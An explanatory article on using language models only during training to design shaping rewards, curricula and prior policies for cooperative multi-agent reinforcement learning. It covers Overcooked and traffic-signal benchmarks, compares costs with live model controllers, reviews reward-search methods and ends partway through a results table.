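# Using language models only during training to design cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning

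## Cooperative multi-agent learning and the two places for a language model

Cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL) is the branch of machine learning in which several agents learn, by trial and error, to maximise a shared objective. An agent can be a warehouse robot, the controller of one traffic light or a character in a game. Each agent follows a policy, usually a small neural network, that turns its observations into actions. A learning algorithm, the learner, adjusts the policies so that the team collects more reward, a number that the environment returns for good results. In recent years researchers have added large language models to this process in two places. A model can run inside the finished system and choose what the agents do, or it can help set up the training without being part of the finished system. The second arrangement is called training-time design.

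*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) introduces a small benchmark based on the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks move about a grid. They carry onions to a pot one at a time, three onions cook for 20 time steps, and then a cook must fetch a dish, put the soup in it and take it to the serving area. Both cooks receive 20 points for each delivery, whoever did the work. These points are the task reward, which defines the actual objective and which researchers use to judge the result. The layouts call for different kinds of teamwork. In Cramped Room the cooks easily bump into each other, and in Forced Coordination neither can serve a dish alone.

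### The formal setting

The usual mathematical model of such a problem is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process (Dec-POMDP). *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Amato, 2024) defines it, in slightly different notation, as the tuple ⟨I, S, {Aᵢ}, T, R, {Ωᵢ}, O, H, γ⟩.

| Symbol | Meaning | In the kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| I | the set of n agents | two cooks |
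| S | the possible states of the world, with a distribution over starting states | where the cooks stand, what they hold, what is in the pots and on the counters |
| Aᵢ | the actions open to agent i; a joint action **a** contains one from each agent | four moves, waiting, and "interact": 6 × 6 = 36 joint actions |
| T(s, **a**, s′) | the probability that joint action **a** in state s leads to state s′ | a cook who holds an onion, faces a pot with room in it and interacts adds the onion |
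| R(s, **a**) | one reward for the whole team | 20 for a delivery, otherwise 0 |
| Ωᵢ | the observations that agent i can receive | views of the kitchen |
| O(**a**, s′, **o**) | the probability that the agents observe **o** after **a** has led to s′ | each cook sees everything |
| H | the horizon, or number of steps in an episode | 400 in the experiments of Carroll and colleagues |
| γ | the discount factor, between 0 and 1 | the experimenter's choice |

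At every step the agents act simultaneously, the state changes, each agent receives its own observation and the team receives one reward. Agent i remembers its past observations and actions as a history hᵢ, and its policy πᵢ maps that history to an action or to probabilities over actions. The joint policy π is the collection of these individual policies. The return of an episode is the discounted sum of its rewards, and the aim is to find the joint policy with the highest expected return:

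J(π) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … + γᴴ⁻¹r_(H−1) ]

Discounting makes delay expensive. With γ = 0.99, a soup served at step 60 adds about 10.9 to the return instead of 20.

Most of the difficulty arises because each agent must act on its own observations. An agent's policy must specify an action for every history the agent might encounter. The number of histories grows exponentially with the horizon, and the number of possible policies grows exponentially with the number of histories. Amato reports that solving a finite Dec-POMDP optimally is NEXP-complete, while the case of a single decision-maker who sees the whole state is P-complete. These are worst-case results, and practical methods are designed to find good policies rather than optimal ones.

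Overcooked is a mild case because, as Carroll and colleagues model it, every agent sees the full state. *JaxMARL* (Rutherford, Ellis and colleagues, 2023), a library of fast benchmarks, also classes it as fully observable. The cooks still have to agree on who does what, but success in Overcooked is weak evidence that a method will work for teams whose members see different things.

### Training together, acting apart

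Most current methods take advantage of training in a simulator, where the programmer can observe everything. Under centralised training with decentralised execution (CTDE), the learner uses information about the whole team to train the policies, and each deployed agent then acts on its own observations. Amato knows of no formal definition of CTDE and uses the term broadly to include any use in learning of information that is unavailable during execution. Some authors call this training phase "offline", meaning that it is separate from execution, but the agents still gather fresh experience in the simulator rather than learning from a fixed dataset.

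The survey *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Intelligent Transportation Systems* (2025) describes centralized training with decentralized execution (CTDE) as the dominant coordination model in the field. It also notes that CTDE requires central infrastructure for training, which may be infeasible in a fully distributed system or where privacy restricts what agents can share.

Three CTDE learners matter most for what follows.

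- MAPPO (multi-agent proximal policy optimisation) improves each agent's policy in small, bounded updates, with guidance from a shared critic, a network that sees the global state and estimates how much reward is still to come.
- MADDPG (multi-agent deep deterministic policy gradient) also relies on a critic that sees the whole team, but it trains policies that output one definite action, typically a continuous quantity, and it reuses stored experience.
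- QMIX learns a score for each agent's actions and combines the scores into a team value that never falls when an individual score rises, so that the agents can each pick their own top-scoring action and together arrive at the top-scoring joint action.

The critic and QMIX's combining network are used only in training. The choice of learner matters because a language model might improve an older learner more than a stronger one. Amato says MADDPG is no longer widely used because newer methods such as MAPPO often perform better. Rutherford and colleagues ran ten seeds (independently randomised training runs) per task on three benchmark families and found that MAPPO-type methods clearly outperformed those in QMIX's family.

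### Why a rare team reward is hard to learn from

Reward in the kitchen is sparse, meaning that almost every step earns none. To earn the first 20 points, the cooks must press "interact" at least nine times in the right places (three onions picked up, three put in the pot, then the dish, the soup and the serving area). They must also walk between these places and wait for the soup to cook. *BCR-DRL* (2024), which pairs an artificial cook with a human one, describes the same chain of steps leading to its shared reward. Sparse reward creates an exploration problem, because untrained agents act more or less at random and every episode scores zero until they happen to complete the whole chain. Until then, the scores provide no basis for favouring one episode's behaviour over another's.

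When a soup does arrive, the next problem is credit assignment, which means working out how much each agent and each action contributed. If the delivery comes at step 60, the two cooks have taken 120 individual actions, and both receive the same 20 points even if one of them spent the time blocking a doorway. The shared reward still carries some information about individuals, though it is noisy. Amato reports that methods which train separate policies on the joint reward converge, under suitable assumptions, to a local optimum, meaning a joint policy that no small change improves, although the team may be stuck with a poor one. *The End of Reward Engineering* (Su, Sun and Yu, 2026), a position paper, therefore goes too far in stating that a team reward "provides no gradient for individual improvement".

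Each cook is also part of the other's environment, so a route for carrying onions that used to work can fail once the partner starts using the same corridor. Researchers call this non-stationarity, and a critic that sees the whole team can reduce it but not remove it. Carroll and colleagues found that agents trained together adapted to each other rather than learning to work with partners in general. In the Coordination Ring layout, these agents usually expected traffic to flow in only one direction during a given part of the task. Humans had no such preference, so the agents kept colliding with them until the human gave way.

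### Shaping rewards, curricula and prior policies

Designers have long helped learners past these obstacles by hand. One way is a shaping reward, an extra reward that guides learning and plays no part in evaluation. Carroll and colleagues paid their cooks a little for putting an onion in the pot, for picking up a dish while a soup was cooking and for lifting a soup with a dish, and they reduced these payments linearly to zero over the course of training. Hand-written shaping that ships with a benchmark in this way is its native shaping. Urgun and Gungor (2026), in *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design*, write the general form for agent i at step t as

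r̃ₜ,ᵢ = rₜ + λ · fₜ,ᵢ

where rₜ is the shared task reward, fₜ,ᵢ the shaping reward for that agent and λ a fixed weight. The shaping term can differ between the cooks although the task reward cannot, which allows it to address credit assignment as well as exploration. It can also do damage. Urgun and Gungor warn of agents that hoard resources or pursue their own subtask while the team's deliveries suffer. One restricted form, potential-based shaping, leaves the best policies unchanged under stated conditions, but somebody still has to invent a useful version of it.

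A curriculum changes the tasks the agents practise on, or the order of those tasks, without changing the reward. The first episodes could start with a cooked soup already in the pot, so that the cooks need only fetch a dish, put the soup in it and deliver it to earn the 20 points. Later episodes could start with an empty pot. A curriculum is often a sequence of contexts, each a setting of the simulator's parameters that defines one training scenario.

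A prior policy is a rough rule for acting, supplied in advance, that guides behaviour directly. An example is "if the pot has room, fetch an onion; otherwise fetch a dish". The learner receives a penalty for departing from the rule, and the penalty usually fades so that the agents can start with sensible behaviour and later improve on it. A bad prior slows learning, and if the penalty never fades, the team can end up performing worse than it would have without the prior.

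All of these devices put knowledge into training that somebody must already have, such as what cooking a soup involves, which kitchens are easier, and what a competent cook would do next. A language model is a candidate for this job because it was trained on a great deal of text about such things and can write code.

### The model as agent and the model as designer

A language model used as an agent chooses actions or plans while the system runs. For example, *LLM-Powered Hierarchical Language Agent for Real-time Human-AI Coordination* (2023) extends the same Overcooked kitchen with several kinds of soup, orders that expire with a penalty, and a chat window. A human player can type or speak to an artificial partner that uses a language model, and the partner can take requests in plain English during the game. A small trained policy can't do this unless someone builds in that ability.

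A language model used as a designer produces something used in training. In Urgun and Gungor's work, the model reads a description of the kitchen and of the signals that the simulator exposes, then writes shaping rewards as short programs. MAPPO trains a new pair of cooks with each program, and the winning program is chosen on task reward alone. The result is a pair of ordinary policies. This fits easily within Amato's broad reading of CTDE, since the language model is another aid available only during training.

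Wu (2025), in *MAESTRO*, a system for traffic signals, also distinguishes "LLM-as-Agent" from using the model to design training, and objects to the first mainly because of the delay and expense of calling a model in a real-time control loop. Su and colleagues likewise insist on keeping the two uses distinct. Using the model only to design training also lets engineers test the finished policies in simulation before anyone relies on them, whereas a model in the control loop may produce something new at any step. However, this approach needs a simulator good enough to train in, and the policies cannot call on the model in situations that training left out.

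Surveys do not always sort methods by when the language model runs. *The Evolving Landscape of LLM- and VLM-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (Schoepp, Jafaripour et al., 2025) sorts them by what the model contributes, with categories for agent, planner and reward. It places RLingua, a robotics method in which a model writes rule-based controllers as priors for a learner, under "agent", although those controllers are training aids of the kind described above. A method counts as training-time design if the deployed system does not call the model, even if that system runs code the model wrote beforehand.

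The multi-agent version is new. All nine works listed under "reward" in the survey's main table train a single agent. In 2026, Su and colleagues still described direct multi-agent demonstrations as limited. Urgun and Gungor's paper dates from March of that year, and *GARDEN* (2026), another system for automated reward design in cooperative teams, dates from October.

Two neighbouring subjects have confusingly similar names. The first is "multi-agent LLM systems", which are teams of language models that talk, divide up work and reason together. *A Comprehensive Survey on Multi-Agent Cooperative Decision-Making Applications* (Jin, Du and colleagues, 2025) covers them alongside MARL as a separate approach to cooperative decisions. They belong with the model as agent, because the language models run whenever the team does. The second subject is the use of several language models to design a reward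 for a single learner, such as one robot arm, with one model drafting the reward and another criticising it. The team here consists of the designers, so the learner does not face the problems of shared credit and shifting teammates.

### The benchmarks

Overcooked, which appears most often in this literature, tests close physical coordination between two agents. SMAX, which Rutherford and colleagues introduced, is a combat benchmark in which a team of units fights computer-controlled opponents. It approximates the older StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge without running the StarCraft II game engine, so agents train much faster. In Level-Based Foraging, agents on a grid collect food items, some of which they can collect only by working together with enough combined skill. Traffic-signal control treats each intersection as an agent that chooses which traffic movements get a green light. Wu's version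 simulates 16 intersections in Hangzhou, China, each with four signal phases.

Training speed matters because a designer that proposes ten rewards needs ten training runs to compare them. In the JaxMARL tests, a single run with a PPO-type learner took about one minute in Overcooked and ten minutes in SMAX. A weakness of the field is that many methods are tested in only one or two environments. Rutherford and colleagues cite a review of 75 recent MARL papers in which half tested on a single environment and a further 30 per cent on two. A method that does well in one environment may therefore succeed partly because of features specific to that environment.

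## What calling the model only in training costs and saves

A language model inside a deployed system costs money at every decision for as long as the system operates, whereas a model that only helps design the training costs a fixed sum. Suppose that N agents each decide every Δ seconds and that each decision takes one call at price c. Running the system for T seconds then costs

C_loop = N × (T / Δ) × c

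Using the model only in training costs

C_design = K × d + M × g

where K is the number of design calls, d the average price of one, M the number of training runs and g the price of the computing for one run. A design call usually costs more than a control call, because the model reads source code or training results and writes longer answers. But the operating time T does not appear in C_design, so the design approach becomes cheaper once the system has run for C_design × Δ / (N × c) seconds. The formula leaves out the computing that the trained policies themselves use, since an ordinary processor can typically evaluate such a small network in well under a millisecond.

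### Sixteen traffic signals

In *Beyond Scripted Search* (Li, Tan and Wang, 2026), a paper on automated reward design, each traffic signal chooses its next phase every 10 seconds. At that interval, the 16 signals in Wu's Hangzhou simulation would make 138,240 decisions a day.

Companies that sell access to language models charge by the token, a fragment of text somewhat shorter than a word, and charge more for tokens the model writes than for tokens it reads. Each call is assumed to send 1,000 tokens describing the junction and get 100 back. Anthropic's *Pricing* page and OpenAI's price list, both from autumn 2026, show matching prices for the two companies' cheapest current models and for their mid-range ones.

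| Model | Price per million tokens, read / written | One call | One day | One year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 or GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 / $0.50 | $0.00015 | $21 | $7,600 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 or GPT-6 Sol | $2 / $10 | $0.003 | $415 | $151,000 |

The result depends heavily on the assumptions. If the cheap model writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning before it answers, its yearly cost rises to about $30,000. Setting all 16 signals in one call avoids repeating the instructions 16 times, but it makes the signals depend on a central controller. Anthropic halves its prices for requests that can wait. A designer drafting several rewards at once could use that discount, but a live controller could not.

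Prices are also falling fast. Su and colleagues put a GPT-4 call at roughly $0.01 to $0.10 and concluded that calling a model at every step was prohibitive. At those prices, the 16 signals would cost between $1,400 and $14,000 a day. According to Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026), OpenAI cut the price of its cheapest GPT-5.6 model by about 80 per cent in July 2026, and GPT-6 Luna now costs half that reduced price or less. For a city, $7,600 a year to run 16 junctions is not obviously too much. Cost is still a strong argument against using a model in a control loop when teams are large, decisions are frequent or the model is expensive, but it no longer rules out every model.

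Latency, the delay between asking for a decision and getting it, has been harder to eliminate. *LIDSA* (2026) describes a system in which a language model assigns right of way at a single junction without signals. The system allows 1 to 5 seconds per call, so it queries the model only every 30 seconds. A car at 50 km/h travels between 14 and 70 metres during a call, so a decision can be out of date when it arrives. A model that slow could not make a decision at every step of Wu's simulation, where each step lasts one second.

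Running a model on one's own hardware removes the fee per call but not the delay. *LLM-Powered Agentic AI for 5G/6G Networks* (2026), a telecommunications survey, gives typical response times of 200 milliseconds to several seconds for models of 30 to 70 billion parameters on one high-end graphics processor (GPU). Some of the network controls it discusses must respond within 10 milliseconds to 1 second. The 16 signals together need 1.6 answers per second, so a GPU that handles one request at a time would have to answer each in about 0.6 seconds.

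*LLM-Augmented Traffic Signal Control with LSTM-Based Traffic State Prediction* (2026) and *Virtual Traffic Police* (2026) both warn about latency and about the risk that a model in direct control of signals will give inconsistent or unsafe answers. Faster and cheaper calls would not remove that risk.

A compromise is to let the model plan slowly while small policies react quickly. *LLM-Powered Agentic AI for 5G/6G Networks* names this as a research priority for mobile networks. Sending a mid-range model one request of the same size every five minutes for the whole traffic network would cost less than a dollar a day. Training-time design saves almost no money compared with that arrangement, so it has to be justified by reliability and by not needing the model to be available.

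### Three patterns of use

The fixed cost depends heavily on when the designer consults the model. The simplest pattern is one exchange before training. The model receives a description of the task and returns a reward, a set of scenarios or a rule for acting, and the learner then trains as usual. YOLO-MARL ("You Only LLM Once") does this with planning functions. This pattern needs few calls and no extra training runs, and designers can reuse the model's output in many later runs. But the model gets no feedback on how its design performed, so a reward that sounds sensible but has a bad effect will shape the final policies unless someone compares it with an alternative.

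Calling the model between complete training runs provides that feedback. In Urgun and Gungor's search for Overcooked rewards, for example, the model receives the trained teams' performance results before it proposes new rewards. This approach can require few calls, but most of the training runs produce policies that nobody will use.

The designer can also call the model within a run. In Wu's MAESTRO, which combines a curriculum with shaping rewards and prior policies, software calls the model for a new reward when the traffic difficulty has changed enough or 10 episodes have passed since the last new reward. This gives the model feedback without restarting training. However, the agents' reward changes as they learn, and the calls recur every time someone trains the system, so four seeds need four sets of calls. A reward fixed before the final training needs no further calls, however many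 seeds are used.

### What MAESTRO and GARDEN spent

Wu gives an unusually full account of one 200-episode run on a single GPU.

| Part of the run | Time | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic simulation | 2.8 hours | 80.0% |
| Updating the policies with MADDPG | 0.65 hours | 18.6% |
| Model calls for the curriculum | 2.5 minutes | 1.2% |
| Model calls for the reward | 1.0 minute | 0.5% |

The model calls took about 3.5 minutes of the 3.5-hour training run. With GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap model, they cost $0.47 per run, and the calls for all twelve runs in the experiment cost $4.44. In the example above, the cheapest live controller would cost $0.47 every 33 minutes. With the GPU included at an assumed $1 per hour, the training run costs about $4, which the live controller would reach in less than five hours. These figures leave out the labour of building the simulator and writing the prompts,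 which could easily cost more than everything else.

The cost breakdown in Wu's appendix assumes about 40 reward calls per run, but the description of the configurations mentions about 80 reward updates. The lower figure is more plausible because Wu's rules require at least three episodes between reward generations, which allows at most about 67 in 200 episodes. The appendix also counts about 80 curriculum updates, so that number may have been copied to the reward updates by mistake. If 80 reward calls were right, the bill at the stated $0.004 per call would be $0.64 instead of $0.47, and the calls would still take only a few minutes.

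*GARDEN* used the model far more, because the model examines training records and writes its own analyses before choosing a reward meant for several scenarios. One search for a SMAX reward took 155 calls and 15.0 million input tokens. Two simpler search methods, which gave the model fixed reports instead, took 18 calls each and sent about twice as much text per call, for totals of 3.5 and 3.3 million input tokens.

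OpenAI charges $2 per million input tokens for GPT-6 Sol, which is closely related to the GPT-6.1 Sol model that GARDEN used. At that price, GARDEN's input would cost about $30 and the input for each simpler method about $7. The actual costs could be higher, because the published token counts exclude the model's output, or lower, because providers charge much less for input that a model has recently processed.

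### The extra training runs

Training is usually the larger expense in a reward search. *GARDEN* developed six candidate rewards for SMAX, in three rounds of two. For each candidate, the model could start up to two trial runs, each a complete training run on a scenario it chose. *GARDEN* then trained agents with each finished candidate on all three development scenarios, and it also needed a baseline with the native shaping for each scenario.

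| Purpose | Training runs |
|---|---|
| Baselines: 3 scenarios | 3 |
| Trial runs: 6 candidates × up to 2 | up to 12 |
| Assessment: 6 candidates × 3 scenarios | 18 |
| Total | up to 33 |

GARDEN needs fewer than 33 runs when a trial run exactly matches a required assessment, because it reuses the result. At about 5 million simulated steps per run, all 33 would take about 165 million steps before anyone trains a team on the scenario where it will work. Each trial and assessment used only one seed. Using three would reduce the risk of choosing a reward that did well by chance, but would raise the maximum to 99 runs.

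Li and colleagues measure the computing a search needs by the number of candidates alone, on the grounds that training accounts for most of it. On a simulated grid of four by four junctions, training and evaluating one candidate took 61 minutes on average. At that rate, the 128 candidates they tried per traffic network would take about 130 hours if run one after another. Running several at once would shorten the wait but not reduce the total computing. On robot-hand tasks rather than traffic, their own search method, in which the model freely inspects earlier results, used about 177,000 input and 22,000 output tokens per candidate. Eureka, an earlier method with a fixed prompt, used about 3,900 and 3,500. At mid-range prices, their method would cost 57 cents per candidate and Eureka 4 cents.

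Training takes more time than the model calls, but whether it also costs more money depends on how fast the simulator is. At the JaxMARL pace of ten minutes per SMAX run, 33 runs would take five and a half GPU-hours. At a dollar an hour, that is $5.50, less than the $30 for GARDEN's input tokens. If each run took 3.5 hours, as in Wu's traffic simulation, the same 33 runs would take about 115 GPU-hours and cost about four times as much as the tokens. An elaborate search with an expensive model can therefore cost more in calls than in training when the simulator is very fast, but most simulators of physical systems are not that fast.

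### When the deployed cost stays the same

Papers on training-time design often claim that it leaves the cost of running the system unchanged, which is true if the deployed policy has the same size and inputs as the one it replaces. Wu and *GARDEN* both meet this condition because each kept the policy network the same in every configuration it compared. A design that gave the agents extra observations, messages from teammates or a larger network would cost more per decision, even if it used the language model only during training.

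The deployed system must also run no code that the model wrote. A shaping reward meets this condition because it is computed only during training. If the agents keep using a route planner that the model wrote, they incur no fees, but the planner takes some processor time at every step, perhaps only a little, and somebody has to test and maintain it.

Reward code adds to training time. Su and colleagues call the overhead negligible, which is true for a simple formula that takes microseconds. One of the rewards that *GARDEN* developed for Overcooked included routes around walls, which can take longer to compute. Over 5 million steps, an extra microsecond per step adds five seconds, and an extra millisecond adds 83 minutes unless the computer evaluates many steps in parallel.

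Finally, the total stays fixed only while the task stays the same. A new road layout or a larger team may need new training, and *GARDEN* warns that a new configuration may also need a new search for a reward. Reusing the old reward avoids that search, but new policies must still be trained. A model in the control loop might need only a revised prompt, though revising prompts also takes work. The prompts for *LIDSA* were refined repeatedly, and it was evaluated at only one junction.

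Which approach is cheaper can therefore depend on how often the task changes. Under these assumptions, a search of GARDEN's size with training runs as long as MAESTRO's would cost about $145. Running the live controller for 16 signals costs that much in a week with the cheap model and in less than nine hours with the mid-range one, so a designer could repeat the search every month and still spend less than on either controller.

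## Writing reward functions as code and choosing among them by training

A reward program is a shaping reward written as code that the simulator runs at every training step. Language models write such code easily, but it is hard to predict whether a reward will produce a good team, because one that looks sensible can still teach agents something useless. Most methods therefore test the rewards by training agents with them, in a loop of five steps.

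1. The language model receives a description of the task and a list of the variables that the program may read.
2. It writes several reward programs.
3. The learner trains a new team from scratch with each program, using the same algorithm and settings every time.
4. Each trained team plays test episodes, and software scores it on the task reward alone.
5. The next prompt includes the best programs and their scores, and the model writes a new batch.

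A made-up program for the two Overcooked cooks might look like this:

```
def shaping(x, task_reward):
    pay = [0.0, 0.0]
    for i in (0, 1):
        if x["put_onion_in_pot"][i]:
            pay[i] += 0.3
        if x["picked_up_soup"][i]:
            pay[i] += 0.5
        if x["bumped_into_partner"][i]:
            pay[i] -= 0.05
    return pay
```

If Train(p) is the joint policy that the learner produces with program p, the aim of the loop is to find

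p* = argmax over p of J(Train(p))

where J is the expected return from the task reward. Nobody can calculate J(Train(p)) without running the training, and there is no gradient to show which change to the code would raise it. The language model's proposals fill that gap. Scoring on the task reward is essential because each program sets its own scale. A program that paid 100 points per onion would give a huge total to a team that never served a soup.

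### Single-robot origins

Ma, Liang and colleagues automated this loop in 2023 with Eureka, a method for training single robots in simulation. Eureka gives GPT-4 the simulator's source code and a short task description, and needs no example of a reward. In *MLREF*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran Eureka in its original configuration of five rounds with 16 candidates each. According to Su and colleagues, Eureka's rewards outperformed those of human practitioners on 83 per cent of 29 robotics tasks, with an average normalised improvement of 52 per cent.

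*Text2Reward* (2023) also turns a description into reward code, which can be revised based on a person's comments about the trained robot's behaviour. Its comparison with expert-written rewards is a demanding test of the generated rewards, because the experimenters tuned the learner's settings for the experts' rewards and reused those settings for the generated ones.

Much of the later work tries to search more efficiently. R* and FORGE combine parts of different programs. RF-Agent uses Monte Carlo tree search, which spends more attempts on lines of revision that have gone well so far. Liu and colleagues observed that rewriting a whole program can throw away a part that worked, so that performance swings up and down between rounds. MLREF keeps a pool of named components instead and builds each reward as a weighted sum of them:

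R(s, a) = w₁m₁(s, a) + w₂m₂(s, a) + … + w_K m_K(s, a)

The weights depend partly on the model's assessment and partly on how closely each component's reward tracked performance during training. If every new version of the pool falls too far below the best earlier result, MLREF returns to the previous pool. Across 17 tasks, Liu and colleagues report gains over the strongest earlier methods of 25.2 per cent on locomotion and 6.6 per cent on manipulation.

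Other work changes the information the model gets about each trained policy. *RDA* (2026) lets a model examine the robot's behaviour visually as well as its scores. On 16 tasks, its policies followed the written instructions much more closely than Eureka's but succeeded about as often. Success scores can therefore miss visible differences in how closely policies follow instructions.

### Urgun and Gungor's search in Overcooked

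Urgun and Gungor adapted the loop to a cooperative team. At each step, a fixed function φ turns the simulator's record of what happened into a list of features, xₜ = φ(sₜ, **a**ₜ, sₜ₊₁, infoₜ). The reward program takes the features and the task reward and returns a shaping reward for each agent, r_shape,ₜ,ᵢ. Training multiplies this shaping reward by a fixed weight λ and adds it to the sparse task reward that both cooks share.

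Before spending a training run on a program, software checks it against what Urgun and Gungor call a validity envelope.

- The program must have the right signature, which means that it accepts the specified inputs and returns one number per agent.
- It must be deterministic, so that the same events always earn the same reward.
- Clipping keeps every output within fixed bounds.
- The program must keep working if the simulator leaves out one of the expected signals.

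If a program has a syntax error or crashes, the model receives the error message and gets a limited number of attempts to repair the code. These checks don't detect bad incentives, so a program that rewards a cook for standing still could pass all of them. Clipping limits the reward at each step but not the total. With λ = 1, a cook who receives half a point at each of 200 steps collects 100 points, as much as five deliveries would earn.

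The search is small, with two generations of four candidate programs. MAPPO trains a new pair of cooks on each candidate for 21 iterations, and the search selects the program with the highest sparse return. Each policy is a network with two layers of 64 units.

### Three diagnostics for the next prompt

A low score alone does not show what went wrong, so Urgun and Gungor add three measurements to the feedback the model receives. They do not use these measurements to choose among the programs.

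Payoff imbalance measures how unequally the program pays the agents. With Sᵢ = Σₜ γᵗ · r_shape,ₜ,ᵢ as agent i's total discounted shaping reward over an episode,

Δ = Σ_(i<j) |Sᵢ − Sⱼ| / ((n − 1) · Σₘ |Sₘ| + ε)

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. For two cooks this is almost exactly |S₁ − S₂| / (|S₁| + |S₂|). Totals of 30 and 10 give 0.5, equal totals give 0, and a program that pays only one cook gives 1.

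Incentive alignment measures whether the agents receive their payments at the same moments. It is the average correlation between the shaping rewards of each pair of agents over the steps of an episode:

ρ = 2 / (n(n − 1)) · Σ_(i<j) corr(r_shape,ᵢ , r_shape,ⱼ)

A value near 1 means the two agents' rewards rise and fall together, and a negative value means one agent tends to gain when the other does not.

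Action coupling measures how much one agent's actions reveal about another's:

NMI = 2 / (n(n − 1)) · Σ_(i<j) I(Aᵢ; Aⱼ) / √(H(Aᵢ) · H(Aⱼ))

Here I(Aᵢ; Aⱼ) is the mutual information between the two agents' actions, and the entropy H(Aᵢ) measures how unpredictable agent i's actions are. The result, normalised mutual information, is 0 if the actions are independent and 1 if each determines the other.

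These numbers can be useful hints, but none of them would make a good target. A program that always gives both cooks the same reward has no payoff imbalance and perfect alignment, but it does not help with credit assignment. In Forced Coordination, where one cook hands ingredients to the other, a good program might well reward the cooks at different moments and so have low alignment. Strong action coupling can come from skilful teamwork or from two cooks repeatedly blocking each other in a corridor.

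Action coupling rose from one generation to the next in all four kitchens. Alignment also rose in every kitchen except Forced Coordination, where payoff imbalance fell instead. Urgun and Gungor calculated these trends only from candidates that had reached a minimum task score, so the trends do not show whether the diagnostics can distinguish good rewards from bad ones.

### Results in the four kitchens

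| Layout | Return without shaping | Best of generation 1 | Best of generation 2 | Deliveries, without shaping → generation 2 | Invalid deliveries, without shaping → generation 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 148 ± 39 | 180 ± 25 | 188 ± 10 | 7.40 → 9.40 | 1.15 → 0.75 |
| Forced Coordination | 32 ± 14 | 55 ± 26 | 103 ± 29 | 1.60 → 5.15 | 0.80 → 0.30 |
| Coordination Ring | 13 ± 5 | 102 ± 28 | 153 ± 24 | 0.15 → 7.65 | 11.30 → 0.85 |
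| Asymmetric Advantages | 231 ± 38 | 322 ± 36 | 381 ± 25 | 11.55 → 19.05 | 6.15 → 1.55 |

The gains are largest where the cooks depend on each other most. In Forced Coordination, the return more than tripled, from 32 to 103. In Coordination Ring, the team trained without shaping hardly improved, while the team trained with the generated rewards delivered regularly. In Cramped Room, where the cooks can more easily succeed by chance, the return rose by about a quarter.

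The baseline is weak, however, because it uses only the sparse task reward and leaves out Overcooked's native shaping. The results show that a program written by a model beats the sparse reward alone over a short training run, but not that it beats a few lines of hand-written code, which is the comparison that matters for Urgun and Gungor's claim to reduce manual engineering. The search also picked its winner from eight training runs, so a fairer baseline would have had eight attempts too.

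The ± figures describe how one trained team's score varied between test episodes. They do not show how much the result would change if another team trained with the same reward but a different seed. Urgun and Gungor do not report the number of seeds, the value of λ or the language model they used, so other researchers could not repeat the experiment exactly.

Some of the published numbers for Coordination Ring cannot be right. The reported baseline of 0.15 deliveries, at 20 points each, would give a return of 3, but the reported return is 13. The 0.15 may be a typing error for 0.65, which would give a return of 13 and match the text's description of the rise to 7.65 deliveries as nearly 12-fold. The reported standard deviation of 5 is also wrong if every episode scores a multiple of 20, because an average of 13 would then require a standard deviation of at least 9.5.

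The stated episode length of 200 steps is also doubtful. Cramped Room has a single pot. Under the standard rules, filling it, cooking for 20 steps and lifting out the soup takes at least 23 steps. This allows at most eight soups in 200 steps, fewer than the reported 9.40. Either the test episodes were longer or the cooking rules were different, so these returns are not comparable with those in other Overcooked papers.

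The best program of generation 2 beat the best of generation 1 in all four kitchens, which is some evidence that the feedback helped. If the second prompt had been no better than the first, this would have happened only about one time in 16. The experiment cannot separate the effect of the diagnostics from that of the scores and the earlier programs, because every version of the search included the diagnostics. Urgun and Gungor say that selecting on the sparse return prevents reward hacking. It removes one common cause, but it can still fail for reasons that a later section explains.

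### Truck platoons

*An Automated Reinforcement Learning Reward Design Framework with Large Language Model* (Wei, Yi and colleagues, 2025) compares rewards written by a language model with rewards written by humans, which the Overcooked study did not do. The study uses GPT-4o to write the rewards and QMIX to train 100 simulated trucks on a network of 41 cities and 202 road links in the Yangtze River Delta in China. Trucks save fuel by driving close behind one another in a platoon, but to form one they must be in the same place at the same time. Depending on the scenario, a truck can wait at a city, change its speed between 60, 75 and 90 km/h, or do both.

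In three scenarios the task score is the profit from fuel savings, at 1.7 units per kilometre driven in a platoon. In the other three it is

J = (distance driven in platoons / total distance) − (total delay / total normal travel time)

which forces a trade-off between saving fuel and arriving on time. Human designers also find such trade-offs difficult. Wei and colleagues cite an experiment in which 83 per cent of experts chose a valid reward for an easy task, but only 47 per cent designed an effective one for a task with several objectives.

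The simulator is complicated, and in preliminary tests the model invented variables or misunderstood how platoons form. The framework therefore makes the model analyse the simulator's code before it writes any reward. The model first receives background knowledge about platooning, then answers questions about the software packages, the states and actions, the conditions under which trucks form a platoon, and the variables relevant to the task. Wei and colleagues hid the code related to the experts' rewards so that the model could not copy them.

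They tested this step by generating 600 programs with the analysis and 600 without it. The analysis raised the share that ran correctly from 90.8 to 99.3 per cent. None of the programs generated with it used undefined variables, compared with 34 of those generated without it. The four remaining failures were syntax errors, mostly missing brackets. This test measures only whether the code runs, not whether it trains good policies.

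The search starts with four programs and then goes through four rounds of revision. In each round the model receives the current best program, its training curve and one of four instructions:

- add a new component and leave the rest alone;
- simplify the existing components;
- change the weights;
- write a new reward based on a different idea.

Each instruction yields one program per round, so the search considers 20 programs in all. New ideas produced the best revision in four of the six scenarios in the first round and in one scenario in the second. In later rounds, small edits always produced the best revision.

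In one scenario, for example, the model was instructed to ignore delay, but its best initial reward still contained a term for time. The new-idea prompt then produced a reward for larger platoons and denser traffic. Two rounds of changing the weights made this reward slightly worse, but the last round improved on it by adding a bonus for keeping a platoon together.

Wei and colleagues also require steady improvement before comparing scores, since multi-agent training can reach a high score briefly and then collapse. They evaluate each team 100 times during training. A program qualifies only if the average of the last 40 evaluations exceeds that of the first 20, the later results vary less than half as much, and the overall trend is upward. Among the programs that qualify, they choose the one with the highest single evaluation. This removes unstable runs, but it could also reject an excellent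 reward that let the team reach a steady high score within the first few evaluations.

| Scenario | Human-written reward | Eureka | Wei and colleagues | Difference from human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel only, waiting | 15,324 | 14,451 | 17,314 | +13.0% |
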